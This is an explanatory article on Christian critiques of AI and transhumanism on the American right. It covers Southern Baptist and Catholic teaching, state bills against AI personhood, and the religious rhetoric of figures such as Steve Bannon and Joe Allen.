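# Christian critiques of AI and transhumanism on the American right

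## The religious ideas, the people who use them, and how a motive can be shown

Christian critiques of artificial intelligence (AI) on the American right are arguments from scripture and church doctrine against some uses of AI, the ambitions of its builders, or the technology as a whole. They come from Southern Baptist ethicists, Catholic writers, state legislators and conservative talk programme hosts, among others. By 2026 these arguments had become part of a quarrel within the Republican coalition between allies of the technology industry and voters who distrust it. It is hard to say how much religion contributes to that distrust, because the same people also object to AI over jobs, children, data centres and the power of large companies.

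### The doctrines and their Bible passages

Most of the arguments start from the image of God. In Genesis 1:26–27 God makes man and woman in his own image, and Christians conclude that every human being has a worth that no other creature or artefact shares. Theologians disagree about what the image is. Some identify it with the power of reason, which makes a machine that reasons at least awkward for the doctrine. Others identify it with a relation to God, or a task that God gave to human beings, and on these views being intelligent does not bring a machine any closer to having the image. Many writers also tie the image to moral agency, the capacity to make moral choices and be answerable for them.

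Idolatry means giving to a made thing the worship, trust or obedience owed to God. The standard passage is Exodus 32, where the Israelites, tired of waiting for Moses, make a calf from their gold earrings and worship it. Because the definition includes trust and obedience, a critic can accuse someone of idolatry even if that person would never pray to a chatbot.

Transhumanism aims to use technology to take human beings beyond their present bodily and mental limits. People often confuse it with posthumanism. The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, distinguishes the two in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). In its account, transhumanists want to overcome ageing and even death, and they keep the human being at the centre. Posthumanists doubt that there is a human form worth preserving, and the radical ones welcome a blurred boundary between people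 and machines. Critics of both often cite the tower of Babel in Genesis 11, whose builders set out to reach heaven and make a name for themselves until God confused their language.

The end times are the last period of history foretold in the Bible, which some Christians believe has begun. Revelation 13 is the passage most relevant to AI. In it, a dragon, identified as Satan in chapter 12, gives power to a beast from the sea. A second beast makes people worship an image of the first, gives the image breath so that it speaks, and bars anyone without a mark on the right hand or forehead from buying or selling. Many Christians identify the first beast with the Antichrist, a deceiver opposed to Christ whom they expect to rule before the end of history. Readers can easily see a chatbot in the speaking image and a digital identity scheme in the mark. Other Christians read the chapter as a coded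 attack on the Roman Empire and don't think it predicts anything about software.

Finally, some critics claim that evil spirits act through AI or inspire its makers. They mean this literally, and can cite the dragon of Revelation 13 or 1 Corinthians 10, where Paul writes that pagan sacrifices go to demons. Many other people call a company or product "demonic" simply because they loathe it, and a transcript does not always show which meaning a speaker intends.

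### The churches and the populists

The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. Its congregations govern themselves, so its public-policy arm, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), can advise Baptists but not bind them. The ERLC took up AI early, issuing a statement of principles in 2019. Nearly 70 evangelical leaders signed it, according to the Biblical Recorder, a Baptist newspaper.

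Popes teach with more formal authority, above all in teaching letters called encyclicals. Modern Catholic social teaching, the church's teaching on work, property and the economy, goes back to *Rerum Novarum*, which Leo XIII issued in 1891 amid the upheaval of the Industrial Revolution. The Daily Caller News Foundation (2026), a conservative news service, noted that Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on the 135th anniversary of that letter. Some American conservatives have claimed the new encyclical, which concerns AI, as support, though the pope belongs to no American faction. In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026), the consultant Devan Patel argued that the pope and the populist right share a framework on children, work and transhumanism, but conceded real differences over military AI and the concentration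 of wealth in the technology sector. Patel also recalled that Vice President JD Vance had said in 2025 that the Catholic Church could give moral leadership on AI and the US government could not.

The populist right consists of conservatives who set ordinary citizens against elites, which now include technology companies. Its best-known broadcaster is Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist in the White House. Joe Allen is the transhumanism editor of Bannon's daily programme, War Room. In an interview with the British podcast Hearts of Oak (2023), Allen said he got the job after Bannon read his article in *The Federalist* about transhumanists who hope to upload their souls. Allen studied religion and science at university. He regards transhumanism as a kind of spiritual quest and distinguishes it from technocracy, or rule by experts through technology, in which he includes digital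 currencies and digital identity. The leading figure in the Senate is Josh Hawley of Missouri, an evangelical Republican and a long-standing opponent of the large technology companies.

### The split on the right

The populists' opponents are in their own party. In *The AI Factions*, a guide to AI politics that she updated after the November midterm elections, Gage (2026) calls the two camps the Tech Right and the MAGA Populists. The Tech Right expects AI to bring abundance. Its members argue that regulation protects established firms and helps China, and they want a single federal law to override state laws. Its funders include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each to the Leading the Future network of political committees, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave another $25 million together with Anna Brockman.

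The MAGA Populists had no committee of their own in 2026. Gage finds them among the voters who rejected data centres, which lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Left-wing populists voted the same way, so the results don't show how many people voted for religious reasons. Other conservative organisers have joined in, and Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026) singled out Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader who helped to organise the rally before the Capitol riot of January 2021.

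The Trump administration has mostly sided with the Tech Right. In a framework published in March 2026, the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws, shield developers from liability and create no new regulator. In September Trump dismissed warnings about AI's dangers as a hoax. He then softened his tone. Reuters reported in early November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

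*AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that Steve Bannon appeared at the same Washington event as Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*, Bannon had set aside his disagreements with progressives over immigration because he considers AI the "defining issue" of the future. Such allies can support the same policy for almost entirely different reasons.

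### One conclusion from four premises: the case of AI personhood

One example is the proposal to make AI systems legal persons. A legal person is anything that can hold rights and owe duties under the law. Corporations are legal persons, so they can own property and pay fines. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) describes an argument by the researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein for letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts, so that courts can hold them accountable. An agent with assets has something to lose by breaking the law, whether or not it is conscious. Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills to bar AI personhood, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs.

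Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, argues from the image of God. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that when asked how he could be confident that AI would never develop inner experience, he answered "imago dei", the doctrine's Latin name, and said that moral agency flows from it. He has also told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human, which seems to allude to Numbers 22, where God gives a donkey speech. If human standing comes from God's act at creation, nothing a machine does can count as evidence that it has the same standing.

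The argument has a gap, though, because corporations do not bear God's image either, and American law treats them as persons. Claggett needs a further premise about what legal rights are. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett 2026), a paper for the Institute for Family Studies, offers one. As John Ehrett describes the founders' understanding, rights follow from the nature that God gave to the holder, so people have a right to free speech because they are speaking beings by nature. Courts have since departed from this understanding by granting broad rights to business corporations, which makes those rights a poor precedent for AI.

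An objection from idolatry concerns what people do to themselves when they honour a machine. Allen told Hearts of Oak that there is a religious idea behind AI, that it "will become a sort of God to human beings". He was talking about devotion and did not mention legal status, but the same reasoning applies to it. A society that grants rights to something it made, and then defers to it, has taken a step towards idolatry. The size of that step depends on the status granted. For example, a rule that lets a court seize a trading program's bank balance seems to involve little worship.

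The demonic claim leads to a stranger argument. Someone who believes it can accept that a real mind speaks through the machine, which Claggett denies, and still refuse it rights because the mind is a demon's. Clear statements of this are less common than language that comes close to it. In an interview that The Blaze wrote up, the host Nicole Shanahan discussed brain chips and laboratory-grown eggs with Allen and called the coming "cyborg machine human" a new attempt at an age-old ploy to steal the human soul. The article does not specify whose ploy it is. Allen once joked that if a "Satanist cabal" ran the world, at least it would have a plan, but that should not be counted as a demonic claim.

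Ehrett also makes an argument from corporate power that needs no religious premises, so a secular populist or an atheist could accept all of it. He argues that AI personhood would insulate companies from liability for the harm their systems cause and entrench the political power of developers. He cites the case of a teenager who died by suicide after using the chatbot service Character.AI. When the parents sued, the company's lawyers replied that the First Amendment protects speech even when the speaker is not human. Legislators also worry about liability. According to a summary by the Missouri House of Representatives, a Missouri bill would prevent companies from using corporate protections to evade responsibility for harm caused by AI.

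The differences would matter if the proposal changed. For example, a legislature might draft a narrow form of personhood that left the manufacturer fully liable alongside the machine. That would answer much of the corporate-power objection, and some populists might stop opposing the idea, but Claggett's objection would still apply in full.

The arguments also do not divide neatly between religious and secular speakers. Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI scientists on 30 October, insisted that machines are tools and not persons, since they have no body and no experience of joy or pain. But he warned that legal personhood would obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing a faceless entity, which is close to the Missouri argument.

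### What would count as evidence of motive

Claggett's appeal to "imago dei" is about as plain a religious reason as a politician can give, but it doesn't establish his motive. The belief may have caused his opposition, in which case he would not object to AI personhood without it. He may have already opposed the idea for another reason, such as distrust of technology companies, and then found a justification in Genesis. Or he may have several reasons and offer the religious one because he expects his listeners to respond to it. None of these possibilities requires bad faith, and all three may be true of the same person at different times, even within a week.

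The history of the bills gives some reason for caution about attributing them to religion. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an essay by researchers who examined all of them, lists religion as a motive alongside corporate liability, child safety and hostility to environmentalism. The first bill, in Idaho in 2022, predated ChatGPT. Its supporters mainly wanted to stop courts from treating rivers and animals as persons, and AI was almost an afterthought. Many later bills repeat earlier wording nearly verbatim. So a sponsor in 2025 may sincerely cite Genesis in support of wording that other people wrote to deny legal personhood to rivers.

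*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the *California Law Review*, offers a rival account of the legislators' thinking. Drawing on the legislative history and conversations with state representatives, it concludes that they judge personhood by genetics. They declared embryos to be persons because embryos are genetically human, and they deny personhood to AI because it is not. On this account, religion still plays a part, since many supporters of embryo laws are religious, but its influence came earlier, in the abortion debate, so a count of Bible references in AI hearings would miss it.

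A church document is good evidence of reasoning because it sets out premises in order, lists the people who agreed to them, and has a date. Baptist leaders signed the ERLC statement in 2019, so they cannot have devised its theology to present the Republican quarrel of 2026 in religious terms. A list of signatories does not, however, show what ordinary churchgoers believe.

Broadcasts reach more people and are harder to interpret. In American Family Radio's *AI Leaders Warn of Safety Dangers, Trump says it's a conspiracy* (2026), the lawyer Jenna Ellis opened her 15 September morning programme by declaring that Americans' rights come from God, then turned to the day's AI news. The billed topics were regulation, human interaction and the Republican Party's difficulties. Listeners who hear about faith and AI within a few minutes may well connect them, but the sequence does not prove that Ellis's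 views on one led to her views on the other. A speaker's history can be better evidence of motive. Allen was studying religion and writing about transhumanists' hopes for their souls before Bannon gave him a platform. He is therefore unlikely to have taken up the religious argument merely to suit the War Room audience, though his history does not show why Bannon wanted him.

Surveys reach people whom documents and broadcasts leave out. A pollster can test whether churchgoing Republicans distrust AI more than Republicans of the same age and education who never attend church. A gap would suggest, but not prove, that religion matters, because churchgoers differ from other people in ways that few questionnaires capture. Asking respondents for their reasons is of limited help, since people can come up with a reason after the fact. To learn whether religious language persuades, a researcher can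 give one random group a religious argument against AI and another a secular one, then compare their answers. The experiment would show how an argument affects its audience, but not why the speaker believes it.

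## What Southern Baptist and Catholic documents teach about AI

### The Baptist statement of 2019

The ERLC published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* on 11 April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. It has twelve articles, each with an affirmation and a denial. Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) counted about 65 initial signatories, including Southern Baptist president J.D. Greear. Later Baptist accounts give slightly higher numbers. WORLD's *Evangelical leaders speak out on AI* also named Jim Daly of Focus on the Family and John Stonestreet of the Colson Center, who lead conservative ministries outside the Southern Baptist Convention.

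The signatories reason from Genesis that God made human beings in his image and gave "dominion and stewardship" over creation to them alone. They conclude that nobody should assign technology "human identity, worth, dignity, or moral agency". Under Article 3, people may use AI to inform their moral decisions, but they can't hand over their accountability, because God will judge only human beings, both for what they do and for what their tools do. By this reasoning, a doctor who follows a program's bad advice is still responsible for what happens to the patient.

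This argument depends very little on what AI can do. In a passage quoted in Religion News Service's *Evangelicals issue principles on benefits, challenges of artificial intelligence* (2019), the signatories accept that AI "often mimics or exceeds human ability" but deny that people can cede moral responsibility to any AI "that will ever be created". Like Claggett's appeal to creation, the argument does not weaken as AI improves, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that God made human beings. An atheist could still accept the rule about moral responsibility on other grounds.

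Some articles have more practical content:

- **Data:** Privacy and personal property are rights that neither states nor corporations may violate. Consent is necessary but isn't enough to make every use of personal data ethical, even when it is informed.
- **Work:** Technology should improve work, which is "part of God's plan for human beings", and not replace it. People shouldn't move towards "lives of pure leisure" even if greater wealth makes that possible.
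- **Sex:** AI should not "intrude upon or substitute for" sex between husband and wife.
- **War:** Nobody can delegate "human agency or moral culpability in war" to AI, and no nation may use it for genocide, terrorism or torture.

The article on work is the most surprising of these. Some people in the AI industry promise that machines will free everyone from having to earn a living, but the signatories would reject this even if it were possible.

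None of this rejects AI. Russell Moore, then the ERLC's president, said at the launch event that the technology could spread translations of the Bible and already let blind believers listen to scripture on a smart speaker. He also said in a press release that no issues kept him awake at night like those surrounding AI and technology. Jason Thacker, who developed the text with help from specialists, called AI one of the greatest opportunities for human flourishing in our lifetime and one of the greatest threats to human dignity. He compared the temptation it presents to the golden calf. But the final article states that "we do not fear what is to come", because nothing that people build can defeat God's plan.

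The calm tone of a conservative church statement on AI in 2019 appealed to at least one libertarian. Taylor Barkley, a programme officer at the Charles Koch Institute, favoured "permissionless innovation", the idea that developers should not need approval before they try something new. He told Religion News Service that he appreciated the statement's aim of reducing fears about technology.

Most of the criticism came from sympathisers. David Brenner, a founding member of the group AI and Faith, told Christianity Today that the text was strong on theology and weaker on the practical problems of new technology. Its rule against delegating culpability in war, for example, does leave open how carefully an officer must check a target that a machine has picked. Tripp Parker, a machine-learning leader at Amazon who had reviewed a draft, found it "anemic" on how sin affects the people who develop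 AI, and wanted a more positive vision of what AI could do. The complaint about sin is more awkward for Baptists, because a statement that puts all the responsibility on human beings needs to explain how they go wrong. In *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence*, Swamidass was glad that religious leaders had taken up the subject but, as an AI scientist and an evangelical, called the document "disappointing".

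### From the 2023 resolution to Brentwood

The 2019 statement carried only the authority of the people who signed it. In June 2023, church delegates to the convention's annual meeting adopted a resolution, "On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies". McWhorter (2023), in *SBC messengers adopt ‘historic’ resolution on the ethics of AI*, reported the ERLC's view that no national denomination had adopted such a resolution before. Brent Leatherwood, who had succeeded Moore, said the resolution would be the cornerstone of the commission's advocacy.

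The Southern Baptist delegates were more explicit about capability than the signatories had been. According to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*, they criticised society for defining human beings by their capabilities rather than by a God-given status. They placed human worth in bearing God's image, "not rooted in what we do or contribute to society". They wanted to approach AI with "eschatological hope rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection". Eschatology is the doctrine of the end times, so the delegates were connecting AI with the end of history, which they treated as a reason for confidence. They did not identify AI with the beast of Revelation 13.

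The latest document is Lifeway Christian Resources' *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), which Southern Baptist leaders drew up at a meeting in Tennessee in April and released in June. It mainly advises pastors to tell their congregations when they use AI, check what it produces, keep church members' private information out of public systems, and never let AI replace counselling or personal discipleship. The statement says AI may help with missionary work but can't be a missionary, because machines are not "moral subjects" and cannot experience salvation.

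Two ideas in the Brentwood text go beyond advice to pastors. One is that all tools "reflect and push the values of their creators", which implies that a careful user can't make a badly designed tool harmless. The other is to "happily embrace our God-ordained limits", even when those limits look foolish to the world. The 2019 signatories had already denied that AI was morally neutral, so the position has been fairly steady for seven years. Thacker may be part of the reason, since The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026) names him as the primary drafter of the Brentwood text too. Still, the heads of all six Southern Baptist seminaries supported it, so it is more than one ethicist's opinion.

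### Catholic teaching and *Magnifica Humanitas*

Catholic documents begin with the same verse of Genesis but give intelligence a larger role. The first paragraph of the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note from its offices for doctrine and culture, describes intelligence as "an essential aspect" of how God created humans in his image. Tornielli (2025), in *AI*, a commentary for the Vatican's newspaper, summed up the note's treatment of machines that seem to reason by writing that AI "performs tasks, but it does not think". *Antiqua et nova* also calls AI "an extension of human power", in a passage quoted in USCCB's *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*, and cites past atrocities as a reason to fear its abuse. Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025) interpreted the note's essential message as that the search for artificial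 intelligence risks becoming idolatry.

Pope Francis approved that note. Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, released on 25 May 2026, has more authority and is much longer, at 82 pages. In paragraphs 7 to 10, Leo contrasts the tower of Babel with Nehemiah's rebuilding of the walls of Jerusalem, where each household repaired its own stretch. According to *‘The Grand Humbling’*, in the pro-Leo newsletter Letters from Leo, the pope is asking today's builders to choose between the two. That choice would make little sense if, as the Catholic editor Matthew Walther believes, AI could only be a Babel.

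In paragraph 99, Leo XIV writes that AI systems have no body, feel no joy or pain, do not mature through relationships and do not "know from within what ...". These are claims about experience, so a higher test score would not refute them. In paragraph 104, he denies that AI is neutral. He later cited that paragraph in his October address to AI scientists, where he said that AI's future depends on human choices and that people must guide its applications, change them and sometimes refuse them.

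Paragraph 107 concerns alignment, the engineering task of getting AI to act on the values its makers intend. Leo objects that a few people choose those values. Better engineering would not remove this objection and might strengthen it, because AI would then act more reliably on the values those few people chose.

In paragraph 110 he calls for AI to be "disarmed". Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports that he said at the launch he had deliberately chosen a strong word to awaken consciences. He meant more than weapons, since he also warned that peace is at risk when technology weakens people's critical sense. But he meant weapons too, and in October he urged the states due to meet in Geneva the next month to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous arms.

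### Does surpassing human beings devalue some of them?

Leo discusses transhumanism and posthumanism in paragraphs 115 to 117. He calls them an "archipelago of conceptual islands" because neither is a single doctrine. Christian Transhumanism, a newsletter sympathetic to human enhancement, summarizes his warning in its response, *On the Magnificence of Humanity*. If people come to see the human condition as an obstacle, they may infer that some lives are worth less than others, and then begin to justify "necessary sacrifices" in the name of progress.

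The inference from "this limit is bad" to "this person is worth less" fails unless one also assumes that a person's worth depends on what he or she can do. A transhumanist can reject that assumption, just as an eye surgeon treats blindness as an obstacle without thinking any less of blind patients.

The argument is much stronger against posthumanists who would welcome humanity's replacement. If an AI ought to replace us because it is more capable, then a being's standing depends on its capability, and a gifted adult would rank above a severely disabled child. A posthumanist might answer that everyone above a certain threshold of ability counts equally. But then the AI would also count equally, and its greater ability would not be a reason to replace anyone.

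Leo's warning can also be read as a prediction that a culture devoted to overcoming limits will lose patience with people who can't overcome theirs. This might happen even if the inference is bad, but showing that it will happen would require evidence of how such cultures treat old and disabled people, which the doctrine of the image of God can't provide. The Christian transhumanist response accepts the warning about extremes and compares emerging technologies to nuclear power, which can serve human flourishing or be used to make bombs.

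Leo also makes a positive argument for the worth of human limits in paragraphs 118 to 122. The National Catholic Register's *Human Dignity and Human Frailty at the Heart of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* quotes him as writing that because people experience vulnerability, suffering and failure, "we can recognize the inviolable dignity of every person". His view is close to the Baptists' embrace of God-given limits, but Leo gives suffering a role in moral understanding.

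He also writes, in paragraph 161, that justice requires access to the benefits of innovation, including care, so he can't mean that every limit should stay. The line between care and transhumanism is hard to draw. For example, a patient with failing kidneys would see a drug that slowed ageing as medicine, but the Vatican's theologians define transhumanism partly by its aim of overcoming ageing.

In a speech presenting the encyclical, Cardinal Fernandez (2026) went through Leo's examples of people who "have helped to make history more human". They include Mother Teresa, Marie Curie, the evangelical missionary Elisabeth Elliot and Benazir Bhutto, a Muslim, as well as parents and nurses. Leo concludes from such lives that humanity, "magnificent and wounded", must not be "replaced or surpassed".

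Christianity has its own hope that human beings will become more than they are. Leo addresses it in paragraphs 127 and 128, where he finds the true "more than human" in grace, God's free gift of a share in the divine life. He therefore disagrees with transhumanists partly about means. Both Christians and transhumanists expect human beings to become something greater, but Christians believe only God can bring this about.

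### Rights for machines, and Dean Ball's objection

Leo made two objections to AI personhood in his October address. The first, which he took from paragraph 99, is that machines have no experience, and it would no longer hold if a machine ever came to have some. His other objection, a worry about human responsibility, would still apply to a conscious machine with a rich company behind it, as would the Baptist rule against ceding accountability. Leo also said that people must always keep informed and responsible oversight of decisions about life, freedom and force, and gave the example of a person whose name goes on a target list or into a border database.

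Dean Ball, who was the organising author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and has since left the government, thinks Pope Leo has avoided the harder question of where human meaning comes from in an age of thinking machines. He wanted the church to answer it, and thought it had taken up European-style regulation instead. As Letters from Leo reported, Ball wrote that humanity is building machines smarter than itself in the kinds of thinking it cares about most, and that this will be "a kind of grand humbling for humanity". He thinks Leo denies the humbling by "saying that AI cannot 'really' this and that".

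The newsletter replies that Leo spends most of his 42,000 words on that question, and that resigning ourselves to the humbling would be idolatry. The first point is fair, because Leo's account of limits, relationships and grace is an account of human meaning, whether or not one accepts it. The charge of idolatry is weaker, because people can admit that a machine does better mathematics than any human being without worshipping it or giving it the trust owed to God.

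Pope Leo states flatly that AI has no experiences, but he also concedes that its builders have "only a limited understanding of their actual functioning". Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the document's launch and called aspects of these systems "mysterious, even unsettling". This limited understanding makes Leo's denial harder to defend without further argument, though it doesn't show that AI feels anything. Yuval Levin of the American Enterprise Institute made a related complaint in *The New Atlantis* that Leo defines AI mostly by what it is not.

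Ball's objection applies less to the Baptists, who granted in 2019 that AI can exceed human ability and who base human worth on something else. Leo could respond the same way, since his defence of limits already separates worth from performance. But this response would settle only what human beings are owed. Many Christians think it is wrong to torment a dog, even though it does not bear God's image, so they would still have to ask how to treat a machine that could suffer.

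### Regulation and private power

The two traditions agree on most of the theology. Both teach that only humans bear God's image, that machines are tools rather than moral agents, and that these tools are not neutral. Neither tells believers to avoid AI.

The documents differ over what governments should do. The 2023 Baptist resolution says that human dignity must be central to "any ethical principles, guidelines, or regulations", which is compatible with either extensive or minimal regulation. The Brentwood text does not call for legislation, but this is weak evidence of opposition, since its subject is ministry and the ERLC lobbies in Washington separately. The two documents alone do not indicate which AI bills a Baptist ought to support.

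Leo is far more definite. According to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026), his encyclical calls for robust regulation and asks developers to put the common good before profit. In October he said that the ethical principles were largely known and that the most urgent need was for institutions, above all international ones, to apply them with shared standards and independent oversight. In a speech that the Vatican (2026) published in August, he told Catholic legislators that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely", but he still asks for much more government than "permissionless innovation" allows.

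The documents differ just as much on private power. The Baptist documents treat power mainly as a matter of conduct. Corporations must not violate privacy, data must not serve the powerful at the expense of the weak, and nobody should deceive others to accumulate power. A giant company that behaved honestly could meet all these demands. Leo objects to the concentration of power itself, because it lets a few people choose the values of systems that everyone else must live with. Anna Rowlands, a theologian who spoke at the launch, asked how society could resist "such distorting concentrations of power in the hands of the few". Olah, who works in the industry, said that ambition, competition and financial pressure influence developers, who need "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

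A populist who wants to curb the AI companies will find more to quote in the pope's writings than in Southern Baptist documents, but would have to leave out the pope's passages on international institutions.

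## AI as idol, false religion or demon in conservative media and sermons

Conservative broadcasters and preachers draw on the same doctrines as the Baptist and Catholic documents but define their terms much more loosely. In one programme, a listener may hear that people are coming to worship AI, that transhumanism is a religion competing with Christianity, and that something satanic is happening in the laboratories. A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. An atheist could agree that transhumanism works like a religion, and a Christian who believes in demons may think that a chatbot is only software.

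### Worship of the machine

People who accuse the AI industry of idolatry can quote technologists to support the charge. In *The Rise of Technopaganism*, Stonestreet and Sunshine cited an interview in which the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson said that "we are creating God" in the form of superintelligence. The Irish Times (2025) described a video in which the podcaster Joe Rogan wondered whether Jesus might return as an AI, since nothing is "more virgin than a computer".

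The argument is roughly that some builders of AI describe it as having God's attributes, and that anyone who believes them will let it direct their life and so give an artefact what belongs to God. James Poulos, who hosts a programme on the conservative network BlazeTV, added in September 2023 that people who lack authorities they can trust "will start worshiping just about anything", according to Blaze Media's *There’s an insidious movement sweeping across the globe* (2023).

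The argument is weak where it moves from relying on something to worshipping it. Drivers obey satellite navigation all day without giving it anything they owe to God. Poulos's claim that everyone always worships something doesn't help, because it would make any strong enthusiasm count as idolatry.

N.T. Wright, an English New Testament scholar and former bishop of Durham, said in remarks reported in The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026) that God charges human beings, as bearers of his image, with responsibility for the world. Wright does not want AI to take over that responsibility. By this standard, people can safely ask a chatbot for a recipe but should not let it decide whether to put a parent in a nursing home.

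Higgins (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *AI Has a God Problem*, reported that Pastor Joseph Hutchinson began a sermon at Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina, with the Book of Revelation and warned the congregation that "AI wants to be God". The quoted warning is aimed at AI itself more than at the people who might worship it.

Hutchinson, who is 74, told Higgins that questions from his congregation of about 150 had prompted the sermon. He said that in roughly 50 years of preaching he had never heard people so anxious, even about wars or the economy. He also said that when people hear predictions of doom, they conclude that the preacher and the Bible were right. In Orangeburg, then, the fear seems to have come before the sermon. News about AI may be making prophecy more believable there, though people who take their worries to a Baptist pastor probably already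 have beliefs about how the world will end.

### Transhumanism as a rival religion

Joe Allen, War Room's transhumanism editor, makes the fullest case that transhumanism is a religion. Skyhorse and War Room jointly published his book, *Dark Aeon*, in August 2023, with a foreword by Steve Bannon. Allen defines transhumanism as "the great merger of humankind with the Machine" and thinks the merger has already begun, with billions of people using smartphones.

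Allen explained his reasoning in interviews that autumn. In the Christian Broadcasting Network's *'Digital Abomination'*, he started with scientism, the belief that science will answer all the questions that religion tries to answer. Transhumanists, he said, go further and expect technology to be the instrument of salvation. He told Poulos that they take scientific facts and project the past progress of technology into "something like religious prophecy". He accepted that transhumanism is also a scientific worldview, but he thinks the religious part matters most.

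Allen also thinks the ideal has changed. Early transhumanists such as the biologist Julian Huxley hoped to make people stronger, cleverer and more beautiful, while their successors hope for a machine that excels in all three. The Vatican's theologians would call much of this posthumanism. Allen uses one name for both, but distinguishes a gentle version, which transforms human beings, from a harsh one, in which machines replace them.

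The last part of the book is about religion, and much of it concerns Gnosticism. This is a name for early religious movements, many of which taught that a lesser power made the material world and that secret knowledge could free the soul from it. Allen told Hearts of Oak that the Gnostics had inverted the Christian story and that transhumanists have now inverted the Gnostic one. He thinks the wish to overcome the body makes no sense without this background, but he doesn't equate the two. (The transcript has him deny being an "everything's narcissism" kind of person, evidently a mishearing of "Gnosticism".)

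One of his examples is Sophia, a humanoid robot. He told CBN News that its maker, David Hanson, took the name from a character in Philip K. Dick's novel *Valis* who represents the Gnostic figure Sophia. Hanson's choice of name is little evidence of what engineers at other companies believe.

A critic can reply that a worldview can resemble a religion without being one. Communists also had a theory of what was wrong with the world, a means of rescue and a promised end of history. If those features are enough to make something a religion, the word covers most ambitious political movements. Allen's definition makes the problem worse, because someone scrolling on a phone takes part in his "merger" without believing anything about salvation. Calling a worldview religious also doesn't show that it is false, especially to a Christian audience.

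Allen could answer that he is explaining a motive. Facts about computer chips don't explain why anyone would want to leave the body behind, so the desire must have another source. That is a fair point, but the source could be the wish not to die, which most people have without Gnosticism.

His own faith seems sincere and rather uncomfortable. He told Hearts of Oak that he is a Christian but often avoids the label because he falls so far short of it. He made one chapter a "confession" so readers would know where he stood, and complained about religious writers who use the cross "as a billboard" for their work.

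Yet for most of that interview he talked about power. He said digital currency would let governments or banks cut off their opponents, and he expected his own side to do the same if it returned to office. Chatbots could produce propaganda tailored to each group, he said, and driverless lorries could never stage a protest like the truckers' convoys because someone could switch them off. He also treated the boundary between people and machines as the last in a series of borders under attack, after those between nations, sexes and races. A reader angry about immigration or vaccine mandates could agree with much of the book without reading its chapters on Jesus and the Gnostics.

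Even when he brought up the end times, he soon returned to surveillance. He said payment by palm scan was "so on the nose" as an echo of the mark of the beast that it might almost be a prank on Christians. But he did not claim that the scanners fulfil the prophecy, and he then argued that biometric identity allows total control from the top. He also denied a conspiracy, because the parties involved are too many and too busy fighting each other. If someone destroyed the World Economic Forum, he said, the same project would continue in Silicon Valley or Shenzhen.

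### What Bannon adds on War Room

Bannon turns Allen's theory into class politics. Media Matters' *Steve Bannon's latest crackpot theory* quotes him from a 26 February broadcast of the programme then called War Room: Pandemic. He described transhumanism as "a religion of the technocratic elite" and predicted that, like communism, it would be "the God that failed". He thought the elite wanted eternal life because they were atheists and materialists, and he cast ordinary people only as victims of the new religion.

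He went further on War Room, where, according to Truthdig's *Machine Learning MAGA*, he said his "thesis" is that "the Antichrist is actually being built today in these research labs". Truthdig places him among a growing number of Christians who reason backwards from prophecy. They believe that one ruler will deceive and dominate the whole world. It is hard to picture any human doing this, but a superintelligence could do it or help a human ruler do it, so the prophecy now looks plausible to them. This reasoning shows only that AI could fit the passage, and earlier readers found that barcodes fitted it too.

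It is not clear how literally Bannon means any of this. Allen told Salon (2025) that he didn't think Bannon meant his language about Elon Musk and other technology billionaires literally. As Bannon's colleague, Allen has reason to make him sound sensible, but he also knows him far better than most critics do. His remark about billionaires doesn't settle what Bannon means by the Antichrist, and "thesis" is an odd word for a figure of speech. The Antichrist claim is about the end times and should not count as a claim about demons, since many Christians expect the Antichrist to be a man.

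Bannon can also argue against AI without religious language. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) covers the September event in Washington where he and Bernie Sanders both spoke. Bannon attacked AI billionaires for moving too fast and wanted Trump to take executive action, because legislation would be slow and complicated. In the quoted remarks, he came closest to Revelation when he mentioned the "bottomless pit abyss of the downside", but "bottomless pit" is also a common secular expression. He may find the secular reasons sufficient, or he may have left out the Antichrist because of who was in the room.

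*War Room* has continued to cover the religious theme. *The Theocracy of Machines*, a notice from the Christian magazine *Salvo*, which publishes Allen's column, advertised a segment in which Allen described a new spiritual order he saw in the work of Musk and the musician Grimes, where humans must finally submit to machines. On 26 August 2025 the programme featured Grayson Quay, who wrote *The Transhumanist Temptation*.

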